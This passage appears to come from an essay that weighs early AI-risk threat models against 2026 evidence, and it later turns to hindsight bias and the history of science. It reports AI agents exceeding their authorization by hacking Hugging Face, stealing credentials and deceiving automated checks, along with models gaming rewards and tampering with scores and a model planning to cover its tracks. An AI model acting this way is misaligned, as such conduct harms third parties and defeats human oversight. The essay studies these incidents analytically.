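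The reversals show that an assigned role can change a model's recommendation, which makes its advice on upgrades less reliable. They are weaker evidence of a drive to survive. A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned, as a lawyer does for a client, would produce the same pattern, and a model told to speak as the new system has no existing position to preserve. The rates also had no clear connection with ability. Mistral-Nemo did poorly on a hard science test and the Grok model did very well, but their rates were almost the same.

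The same results can look coherent or incoherent depending on what the preferences are about. A model that changes its recommendation contradicts itself if it cares only about the quality of the software, but is consistent if it wants whichever system it currently represents to win. This illustrates Shah's objection to the coherence argument, that one can always describe the outcomes so that the choices look coherent. The interesting question is whether the preference survives a change of role, and in the models with high rates it often didn't.

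Extended reasoning reduced the reversals. For one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the reversal rate was 76.6% in the version that answers directly and 33.2% in the version trained to reason first. This is compatible with the finding by Hägele's group that models were more erratic in attempts where they happened to reason for longer than usual, because the group also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget often made their errors slightly more coherent. A model that reasons for unusually long may be stuck, but a larger budget can give it room to catch its own mistakes.

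### Loopholes that models learn to use

Specification gaming is easier to study than survival drives, because experimenters can build a loophole and see whether the model learns to exploit it during training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, reports on four training environments, each with a flaw that nobody pointed out to the model. One rewarded models for behaving safely in situations that looked like tests. Another used an automatic quality metric that models could raise by copying text. The third let models change the field containing the score, and the fourth let them grade their own answers.

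Models often learned to exploit the flaws. They copied text, altered the score, claimed that wrong answers were right, or behaved safely only when the situation looked like a test. In some cases, their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the cheating spread, so a developer who watched only the usual measures would have missed it. The tricks transferred to other situations to a limited extent. They also passed from a capable model to others trained on its outputs. In several cases, they were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

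These experiments show what training does when a loophole exists, but not how often loopholes occur when companies train their models. The findings fit what Amodei and colleagues expected in 2016, since a language model that edits its score field behaves much like a cleaning robot that disables its own vision. Neither needs a utility function or a plan for the future to do this. Training strengthens whatever earned reward, as Turner's account of reinforcement learning would predict.

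Gaming an objective therefore doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal. Even a model that deliberately pursues reward may have narrow aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode, the single task it is working on. Such a system might tamper with its score on that task without caring about its score on later ones. It would want to take over a data centre only if doing so could raise its score before the task ended. This limit weakens as tasks get longer. The limited transfer in the 2026 experiments also doesn't rule out something worse than a collection of separate tricks.

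### From a useful subgoal to a dangerous one

The experiments support some parts of the early threat model much more than others. The clearest support is for specification gaming, a concern that came largely from the machine-learning side of the early research, which did not assume an explicit utility maximizer. Models' stated preferences have also become more coherent, which counts against the view that a text predictor could have no consistent ranking of outcomes. But models' failures become more erratic over long tasks, whereas the paperclip maximizer was expected to pursue its goal relentlessly.

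Evidence of instrumental behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The shutdown experiments support the first claim and part of the second, since models sometimes act to keep working. They fall well short of showing that agents will pursue power at a catastrophic cost to humanity.

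Thorstad's evidence that language models have such scruples is weaker than the distinction he draws. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said it would not, and gave good moral reasons. This is a single questionnaire answer, open to the same objection as other such answers, and the model was not doing the research or working to a deadline.

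The results also bear on the 2015 research on corrigibility, which tried to find preferences that would make an agent accept shutdown. An English sentence was enough to make most of the models in these experiments accept it, but no one in 2015 had a way to use one. Such a sentence works only because the model gives it more weight than the task, and Grok 4 needed the most emphatic version to comply nearly every time. The early problem would return in its original form if training on long tasks strengthened a model's drive to finish them more than its obedience to such instructions. None of these experiments followed a model through that kind of training, and the newest systems that Migliarini's group tested dated from late 2025.

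## The 2026 incidents and the claim that the old threat model has returned

None of the laboratory experiments followed a model through heavy training on long tasks and then gave it days to work with real tools. OpenAI accidentally came close to this in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, writers on AI risk argued that the attack had brought back the old picture of a machine that pursues its goal at everyone else's expense.

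Most of the facts come from two investigations published on August 26. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's own inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

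### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent is told about a software flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

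Many of the tasks were impossible because the named flaw gave no way to reach the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that it shared a software repository with other agents and left them a request for help, written as a folder name. Others found the request and replied. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the folders as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

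Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking the target. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they expected. Some tried to swap the target software for an easier copy, and others looked for ways to forge the record.

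They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records from other runs of the test. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents discovered previously unknown security flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of them dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 took part in total. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied private data and code. They gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after their first command on a server. Many of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

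Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had seen earlier signs. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the shared repository. Engineers rebuilt it, which wiped the message board then in use, and the tests resumed on July 7.

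### Why the agents attacked

METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 66 in credentials or infrastructure more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was learning about the grader for about 60 agents and finding answers or other agents' attempts for about 30. METR concluded that the attack was mostly an effort to understand the grader. OpenAI put more weight on the search for answers, though it found that many agents continued after they had the correct flag.

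The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged the same limit, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This reasoning contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported in July, before either investigation had finished, that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Of 533 agents that were already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack. A few refused. METR found three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

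The agents also took risks for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, so that the others could learn how the system responded. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run this way, then agreed. It reasoned that its "own utility" was probably near zero already, because it had seen the calculated flag and expected the grader to disqualify it for that.

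METR's figures for motives are its least reliable findings. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR didn't have time to check the model's classification of motives carefully, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

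### Other incidents that summer

OpenAI's case was not the first. *Going rogue*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents at the end of July, the earliest from April, in which models under evaluation had reached the internet and hacked outside organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests. METR links to that report when noting that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

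Scott Alexander describes a related case at Anthropic in *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The model Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic happened to be running a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the tool's output showed the model planning how to cover its tracks.

Because there have been several similar incidents, a freak accident is a less likely explanation. But the known cases come from tests, mostly ones in which models are asked to hack, so they are weak evidence about how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work.

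### The paperclip story after five years out of favour

Alexander wrote that the paperclip maximizer had been "something of a whipping boy" in AI safety circles for five years. He thought one complaint was fair, that real misalignment would be messier than the toy example. Other critics believed that language models had made the whole threat model obsolete. They argued that a language model has no goals. It predicts text, which in practice means imitating people, so they expected it to be nice if developers asked it to imitate a nice person.

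His answer comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast he helped write, which held that the early language models were only a temporary reprieve. Those models could answer questions but not carry out long jobs. Companies wanted agents that could do both, so they would add training on tasks such as coding and hacking. Predicting text would still teach imitation, but training on success would also instil goals. An agent would come to "want" to finish its task, to repeat the kinds of action that had worked before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. Alexander's example of a repeated action is GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use. He called the Hugging Face attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing goals based on task success in unintended ways.

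Häggström was replying to Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, who had told the website Live Science that the models did not go rogue and had developed no agenda of their own. Buckley said that people had built a test that measured success by whether the models reached an objective, had relaxed the security controls, and had underestimated how well the models would find unexpected routes. Häggström accepted nearly all of this. He pointed out that a paperclip maximizer, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, has no agenda of its own either. It causes a catastrophe by relentlessly pursuing the objective people gave it. Since such a machine also "didn't go rogue" in Buckley's sense, the phrase is not reassuring.

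This is a good reply to the reassurance, but both men were too quick to say that the agents pursued the objective they were given. The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent pursuing that objective would have reported that its task was impossible. These agents pursued a pass instead, which is specification gaming. Even "maximizing the score" doesn't describe all of them, since an agent that believed it was already disqualified had nothing to gain for itself by crashing its run to help the others.

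### What training and the design of the test explain

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to training. One agent in training had to recreate a software library that it wasn't allowed to see. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and earned a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no control for setting one, so the agent took over the machine and changed the time directly. Rewards like these strengthen whatever the agent did, as Turner had argued, and this kind of probing became more common during a training run for the research model. OpenAI had also rewarded agents for cooperating through an official channel, and it believes they generalized from this to cooperating through improvised ones.

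The test made the problem worse. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

This explanation is compatible with Alexander's. *AI 2027* had predicted that training on success would produce this kind of agent, and OpenAI's account fills in some of the steps. Shah had complained that nobody could say how people would come to build a utility maximizer. There is now a fairly detailed account of how people come to build agents that pursue a passing grade by illegitimate means.

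OpenAI's follow-up tests are harder to reconcile with a paperclip maximizer. When the models took ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some comparisons. A machine with a fixed goal would not abandon its plans because of a few paragraphs of instructions. However, OpenAI ran these tests on its own models after the event and described some of them as preliminary. Even a hundredfold drop may not be enough to prevent such an incident. If 7 agents had attacked instead of 700, one of them could still have found the exposed credentials and posted them for everyone else.

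The transcripts give little sign of lasting goals. One agent decided that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Omohundro expected agents to protect their utility functions, and an agent that did so would not let another agent redirect it so easily.

Some agents did make explicit calculations of the kind in the paperclip factory example. One planned to tamper with the grader while submitting its work. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil its own result in more than 20%, so it dropped the plan. But a model trained on human text can weigh odds for a single decision without having a utility function that governs all its decisions.

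The agents' projects continued after the agents that started them had stopped running. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and the successor then directed hundreds of other agents. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. This could happen without any agent having a goal that extended beyond its own run. Bostrom described a superintelligence that kept a single top goal inside a single system, so his argument has little bearing on a project that survives in shared notes.

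### The incident and the early threat model, part by part

The table compares the attack with the picture of AI risk in Bostrom's and Omohundro's writings and MIRI's 2014 agenda. "Present" means only that the feature appeared in some form.

| Part of the early threat model | Mark | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single system far more capable than people | Absent | About 1,200 agents on two models, skilled at hacking but often in one another's way |
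| A top goal that programmers wrote down | Absent | Tendencies that training had strengthened, combined with a written task |
| A measure of success that differs from what the designers intended | Present | Agents sought a pass without the exploit that the test was meant to measure |
| A utility function that determines every choice | Unknown | Some agents weighed odds in words, but nobody has shown what inside the model settles its choices |
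| Gathering access and resources as a means to a goal | Present | Agents collected credentials, internet access and administrator rights |
| Protecting the goal from change | Absent | Agents took up goals that other agents suggested |
| A goal that outlasts the task | Unknown | Notes and stolen access survived, but neither investigation tested whether a goal did |
| Resisting shutdown | Unknown | METR's inquiry covered events only up to July 13, before OpenAI intervened |
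| Deceiving people | Present | A few agents gave malicious files innocent labels. Most deception was aimed at automated checks |
| Rapid self-improvement leading to world domination | Absent | Agents shared tools and techniques but did not redesign themselves |

The two unknowns that matter most for judging the danger are whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an investigation of this kind should answer both questions, but both were outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI examined its own training, but no outsider has checked its conclusions.

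The agents' gathering of access is the best evidence outside a laboratory for instrumental convergence, but it is a limited test. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue similar means, and these agents all had versions of the same goal. They also gave up their own runs for the group, whereas the classic argument predicts that an agent will try to keep operating. A defender could answer that continued operation was worth little to an agent that expected to fail anyway, and several of the volunteers wrote that they expected to fail.

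Of the examples in early texts, the attack is perhaps closest to Soares and Fallenstein's circuit board that became a radio. In that example, as at OpenAI, a strong search process found a use for its surroundings that the people running the test had not thought to rule out. The attack also resembles the cleaning robot that disables its own vision, but it has little in common with Bostrom's superintelligence.

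### How much credit one case can give

When chatbots were mild, readers could mistake a change in the technology for evidence that the early research was bad. After a frightening incident, they can make the opposite mistake and take the incident as evidence that the research was good. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander called the attack "the world's most predictable thing" and was puzzled that anyone had changed their mind because of it. He also congratulated Yudkowsky, but for campaigning to slow AI development, not for any technical result.

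Not all experts found the Hugging Face attack predictable. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had spent years writing about risks from advanced AI, but her personal post on Planned Obsolescence is titled "The Hugging Face attack surprised me".

Alexander's own first post also gives a reason to limit the credit. He wrote that AI systems had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers, and that the attack followed naturally from those two facts. Someone who had never read Bostrom could have made the same forecast in early 2026 by watching recent models.

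Suppose a reader thinks two theories are equally likely. The first is that training on success gives agents general goals, much as the early writers feared, and the second is that it gives them a collection of rewarded habits. If an incident like this one had a 60% chance of happening under the first theory and 50% under the second, seeing it raises the probability of the first only from 50% to about 55%. Even a dramatic incident does little to distinguish the two theories if it was about as likely under either. It is much stronger evidence against the view that language models would never do such a thing.

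Alexander made a related point in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thought was reassured by how little harm the attack had done. He said that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain, and that nobody should judge the storm by it. The reply is sound, but it relies on what people already know about hurricanes, and anyone who expects later incidents to be far worse likewise needs evidence beyond this one.

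The research behind a correct warning would not necessarily have helped. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is unsure what the person wants. The agents in July were often quite sure that their users had not authorized the attack, and they continued. Making them less certain about human wishes would not have stopped them. This fits MIRI's old distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it, and it supports MIRI in the dispute with Barnett. But MIRI had no method for producing an agent that cares. The 2015 work on shutdown would not have applied directly either, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack in time to stop it.

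### Early research in OpenAI's response

OpenAI responded with stricter isolation of its test systems, AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, changes to training, and clearer rules about who can stop a run. It did not cite any theorem or method from agent foundations in this plan. Isolation and limited permissions are standard computer security. Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only because current models reason in readable text, which researchers before 2018 had no reason to count on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

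OpenAI refers to one early piece of alignment research, its own decade-old post about a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets, so it kept circling to hit the same ones and never finished the race. OpenAI uses the post to show that reward hacking is an old problem, but takes no remedy from it.

Some of the planned work addresses problems that researchers named in 2016. OpenAI intends to reward agents for recognizing that a task is broken and stopping safely. MIRI's second agenda included mild optimization, which was clearly lacking in the agents that kept hacking for days after they had the right flag. OpenAI may have drawn on that earlier discussion without citing it. If so, it took only the statement of the problem, because the training tasks it describes are new.

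METR ran into a version of another problem on that agenda, informed oversight, when GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators struggled to spot-check this work by hand and largely had to defer to it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy had been too harsh.

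## Psychology and history of science on judging past decisions

After the attack on Hugging Face, Scott Alexander called it highly predictable, while one of METR's investigators wrote that it had surprised her. Nobody can rerun early 2026 to find out what a well-informed person should have expected, but psychologists can run a similar test in the laboratory by telling some people how an event ended and not telling others.

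### What people believe they would have known

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of four possible endings as fact, so three of these groups received a false report. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

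Students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% when students read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all of them, students who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who were not told the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

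Some of that rise could be legitimate, since news of a Gurka victory is evidence about how strong the Gurkas were. The next two experiments therefore asked students to disregard the outcome, which did very little. In the second, students were told to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The correct figure was then the uninformed group's answer, and students still overshot it by 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed the answers of others who had not been told the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points.

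The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated that sentence 5.78 if they believed the British had won, 4.11 if they believed the Gurkas had, and 4.28 if they were given no ending. Someone who reads MIRI's 2014 agenda after July 2026 is in a similar position. The example of a circuit board that became a radio stands out because agents have since made unexpected use of their surroundings, while the pages on programs that verify their successors are easy to skip.

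People can't reliably correct for hindsight bias by recalling what they used to think. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This is a good reason to trust a reviewer's comments from 2016 over the same reviewer's recollections in 2026.

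Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures are from 2024 and 2025. This tally doesn't account for how many people each study tested, and the evidence for hindsight bias isn't limited to studies that used Fischhoff's materials. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but smaller than the most striking examples suggest.

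Thinking about other possible outcomes can reduce hindsight bias. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history, told them which of three diagnoses was correct, and asked what probabilities they would have assigned without being told. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first had to write down one reason in favour of each diagnosis. But when Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people in 2002 for ten ways an event could have turned out differently, the bias grew, apparently because people found the list hard to complete and concluded that the alternatives were far-fetched. Someone judging the 2014 agenda might therefore write down only two or three reasons why advanced AI could have come from explicit planning programs.

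### Good decisions with bad results

People can show outcome bias even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five studies in which students judged medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can expect to live to 65. A bypass would raise this to 70, but 8% of patients die during the operation. His doctor goes ahead with the surgery. The man can expect ten more years without surgery and 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years with it, so the decision looks reasonable. He recovers in some versions of the story and dies in others.

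The students knew they had all the relevant information the doctor had. They still rated the doctor's thinking as better and the doctor as more competent when the patient lived. Students whom Baron and Hershey asked about this let the outcome affect their ratings even though they agreed that it shouldn't.

The first of these studies had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 in a preregistered replication. Unlike the original, the replication had different people judge the good and bad outcomes, which made it harder for participants to notice what the study was about. The bias appeared again. The evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for Fischhoff's original result, although one successful replication is still limited support.

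Remedies for outcome bias are less well established. Ovul Sezer and colleagues reported in 2016 that judges relied more on results when they compared two people, one with good intentions and a bad result and one with bad intentions and a good result. Judges relied less on results when their attention was drawn to the intentions before they learned the results. These experiments support reading a decision's stated reasons before reading about its consequences, although they were about fairness rather than the quality of research decisions.

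Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI is a convenient case because the funder published its reasons. What AI developers built afterwards does not change how good those reasons were.

The same bias may affect decisions before anyone knows the result. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) found, contrary to their expectation, that people were more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances were already high, even though raising the chance from 5% to 10% is worth as much in expectation as raising it from 85% to 90%. The researchers suggested that people anticipate how a choice will look once they know the result. If funders behave like this, they will neglect long shots even when an extra dollar would do as much good on them.

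### A fair judge whose standard has moved

Threat-model drift can mislead someone who has neither bias. For example, a careful reviewer might compare two research proposals from 2014 that nobody carried out, one on detecting an agent's interference with its off switch and the other on filtering abusive text from a program's output. If she asks which would do more about the most important dangers, she may prefer the filter in 2022 and the off switch in 2026. Neither proposal has an outcome to influence her, and she hasn't misremembered anything. Her preference changed because her view of which dangers matter most changed.

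The remedies for the psychological biases don't help her. There is no outcome to hide, and a list of alternative endings doesn't tell her which dangers to count. The events of 2026 taught her something about AI that a funder choosing between the proposals today should use, so her change of mind isn't simply a mistake. But she would be wrong to conclude that the off-switch proposal was better work than she had thought, or that its author had known more.

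Historians use the term *presentism* for judging the past by the concerns of the present. The classic attack on it is Herbert Butterfield's short book *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). Butterfield complained that historians of England divided people into friends and enemies of progress, praised revolutions that had succeeded, and so produced "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Historians of science later made the same complaint about their own subject. A presentist historian of chemistry credits chemists for approaching the theory of oxygen, and treats those who explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston as obstacles. The historian then has trouble explaining why able people found phlogiston useful.

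Butterfield's rule is hard to follow completely. Critics point out that his own later history of the scientific revolution looks rather Whiggish. People also choose which parts of the past to study based on present concerns, and few would read a 2014 research agenda about AI if AI had not become important. A historian can still choose a question because of present concerns without letting those concerns determine the answer.

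### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American agencies tried to measure how much basic research had contributed to later technology, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Pentagon's study was *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned the other, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

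| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft | Five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (a computer-memory material), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique) |
| What researchers traced | 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it | Key events in research and development |
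| How far back | 1945 | The 1850s |
| Share credited to basic research | 9% to science of any kind, and 0.3% to undirected science | About 70% to research with no practical mission |

Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed Project Hindsight, sent teams to compare each system with the one it replaced. They looked for technology that the older system lacked and traced it back through documents and interviews. Isenson separated *directed* research, which scientists do to solve an assigned problem, from *undirected* research, which they do to extend knowledge. The 0.3% for undirected science is about two of the 710 events.

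The starting date mattered because, by Isenson's own figures, directed basic research typically took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. For a missile designed in 1957, a window that opened in 1945 would include a directed study from 1948 but exclude an undirected one from 1932, however much the missile depended on it. The comparison with older systems also excluded any science used in both the old missile and the new one, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. Isenson acknowledged this, and wrote that over 50 years or more undirected research had been of immense value.

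Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that scientists still objected, and that officials were considering a similar investigation of basic research. TRACES used a much longer window than the Pentagon's study. Its account of magnetic ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. Research without a practical mission peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation it contributed to, so the Pentagon's study would have had trouble detecting it.

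By a rough calculation, a 20-year window would by itself lower the share of basic, or non-mission, research from 70% to about 53%. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission research events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented timetable, the window would keep 21 of the 70 and about 19 of the 30.

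That is a large drop from a change of dates alone, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. The two studies also defined basic research differently and chose very different products, and each agency got a result that favored its own budget. Counting events gave every event equal weight, so the science behind the transistor could count for no more than a small improvement to one component.

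Neither study could show how often basic research leads to something useful, because both started from successes. All five innovations in TRACES could depend on basic research even if 99% of basic research produced nothing useful. Similarly, tracing the Minecraft assistant of 2025 back to a framework from 2016 shows that one early idea was eventually used, but not how often early ideas are.

Anyone assessing agent foundations also has to choose a time window. In 2026 the 2014 agenda was twelve years old, which is longer than the typical delay for directed research in Project Hindsight but shorter than the delay for much of the undirected research. The agenda was a bit of both, since it had a practical purpose but no engineers waiting for the results. But it was meant to provide answers before anyone built dangerous AI, so a theorem that becomes useful in 2050 might be too late for that purpose,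 even though it would be a success for mathematics.

Isenson also found that, in a sample of important scientific contributions, the researchers' peers had known about the work and strongly disagreed about its merit. The successful researchers left those peer groups and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding. But his sample contained only dissenters who turned out to be right, so a funder can't use it to estimate how many others left their colleagues and failed.

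### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Defenders of an unfashionable research programme often mention neural networks, which most AI researchers had abandoned by the 1970s and which now dominate the field, but they tend to oversimplify the story.

A *perceptron* is an early neural network, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines have severe limits. The standard illustration is a task called XOR, where the machine must answer yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on. It would need weights that satisfy

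$$w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad 0\le\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta.$$

The first two conditions make the sum of the weights greater than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, the sum is also greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another that both are, and a third can answer yes when the first unit is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers helped with such cases. For larger networks with many layers, they offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited other researchers to test it, but they had no theorem showing that such networks would fail.

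Many readers thought the book had settled the whole question. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron*, a popular account, still credits the critique with triggering the first "AI winter", a long lull in the field. Olazaran (1996) disputes this in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. He argues that the proofs were open to several interpretations, and that the harshest prevailed because symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, was becoming an established discipline with its own money and authority. Papert later told the story as a mock fairy tale in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, two sister sciences compete for the riches of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, and he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White.

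Researchers also left the field for different reasons. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) treats three groups separately. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had struggled to train networks with several layers and moved into adaptive signal processing. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI and robots. Both had begun to move before *Perceptrons* appeared. Rosenblatt carried on, but he died in 1971.

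Neural network research revived when researchers could train several layers at once. Rosenblatt's units were either fully on or fully off, so a tiny change to an early weight usually left the final answer unchanged, and researchers couldn't tell which way to adjust the weight. *Backpropagation*, which became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, uses units whose outputs vary smoothly. It works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Hardware also mattered. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that early machines built for neural networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

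Minsky and Papert's 1969 theorems are still true, but they didn't cover networks with more layers, and their critics were right about those. People had treated a proof about a restricted class of machines as if it applied to a much wider class. They did something similar when they treated harmless chatbots as a refutation of claims about utility maximizers. The revival of neural networks doesn't show that funders in 1970 were foolish, because nobody could yet train the networks that would later succeed. A modest grant to keep a few people studying them would have been easier to defend than a large programme.

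### A theory that stayed dead

In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are tiny vortex rings, like smoke rings, in a frictionless fluid that fills all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a vortex in such a fluid would last forever, which would explain why atoms don't wear out. Rings with different knots might be different chemical elements. Talented people worked on the idea for about twenty years, among them J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron. But nobody could show that the rings would be stable or derive the weights of the elements, and Kelvin eventually gave up on the idea. Physicists later explained atoms in an entirely different way.

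Vortex atoms in 1895 would have looked much like neural networks in 1975. Both had attracted able people and produced respectable mathematics, but had got stuck on a central problem. Only neural networks were later revived. People remember the revivals, which makes them seem more common than they are, so a period of neglect is not evidence for a theory.

Kelvin's failed theory led his friend Peter Guthrie Tait to draw up tables of knots in order to classify the elements. The tables became an early contribution to the mathematics of knots, which biologists now use to study tangled DNA. Logical induction could similarly prove useful in another field even if it never helps anyone align an AI system.

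Kelvin's theory was false, but it was probably worth working on in 1870. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory from *pursuing* it. In his account, scientists accept a theory when it solves more problems than its rivals, but they may reasonably pursue a weaker one if it has lately been solving problems faster. If they pursued only the theories they accepted, they would rarely develop new theories, because an established rival will nearly always have solved more problems.

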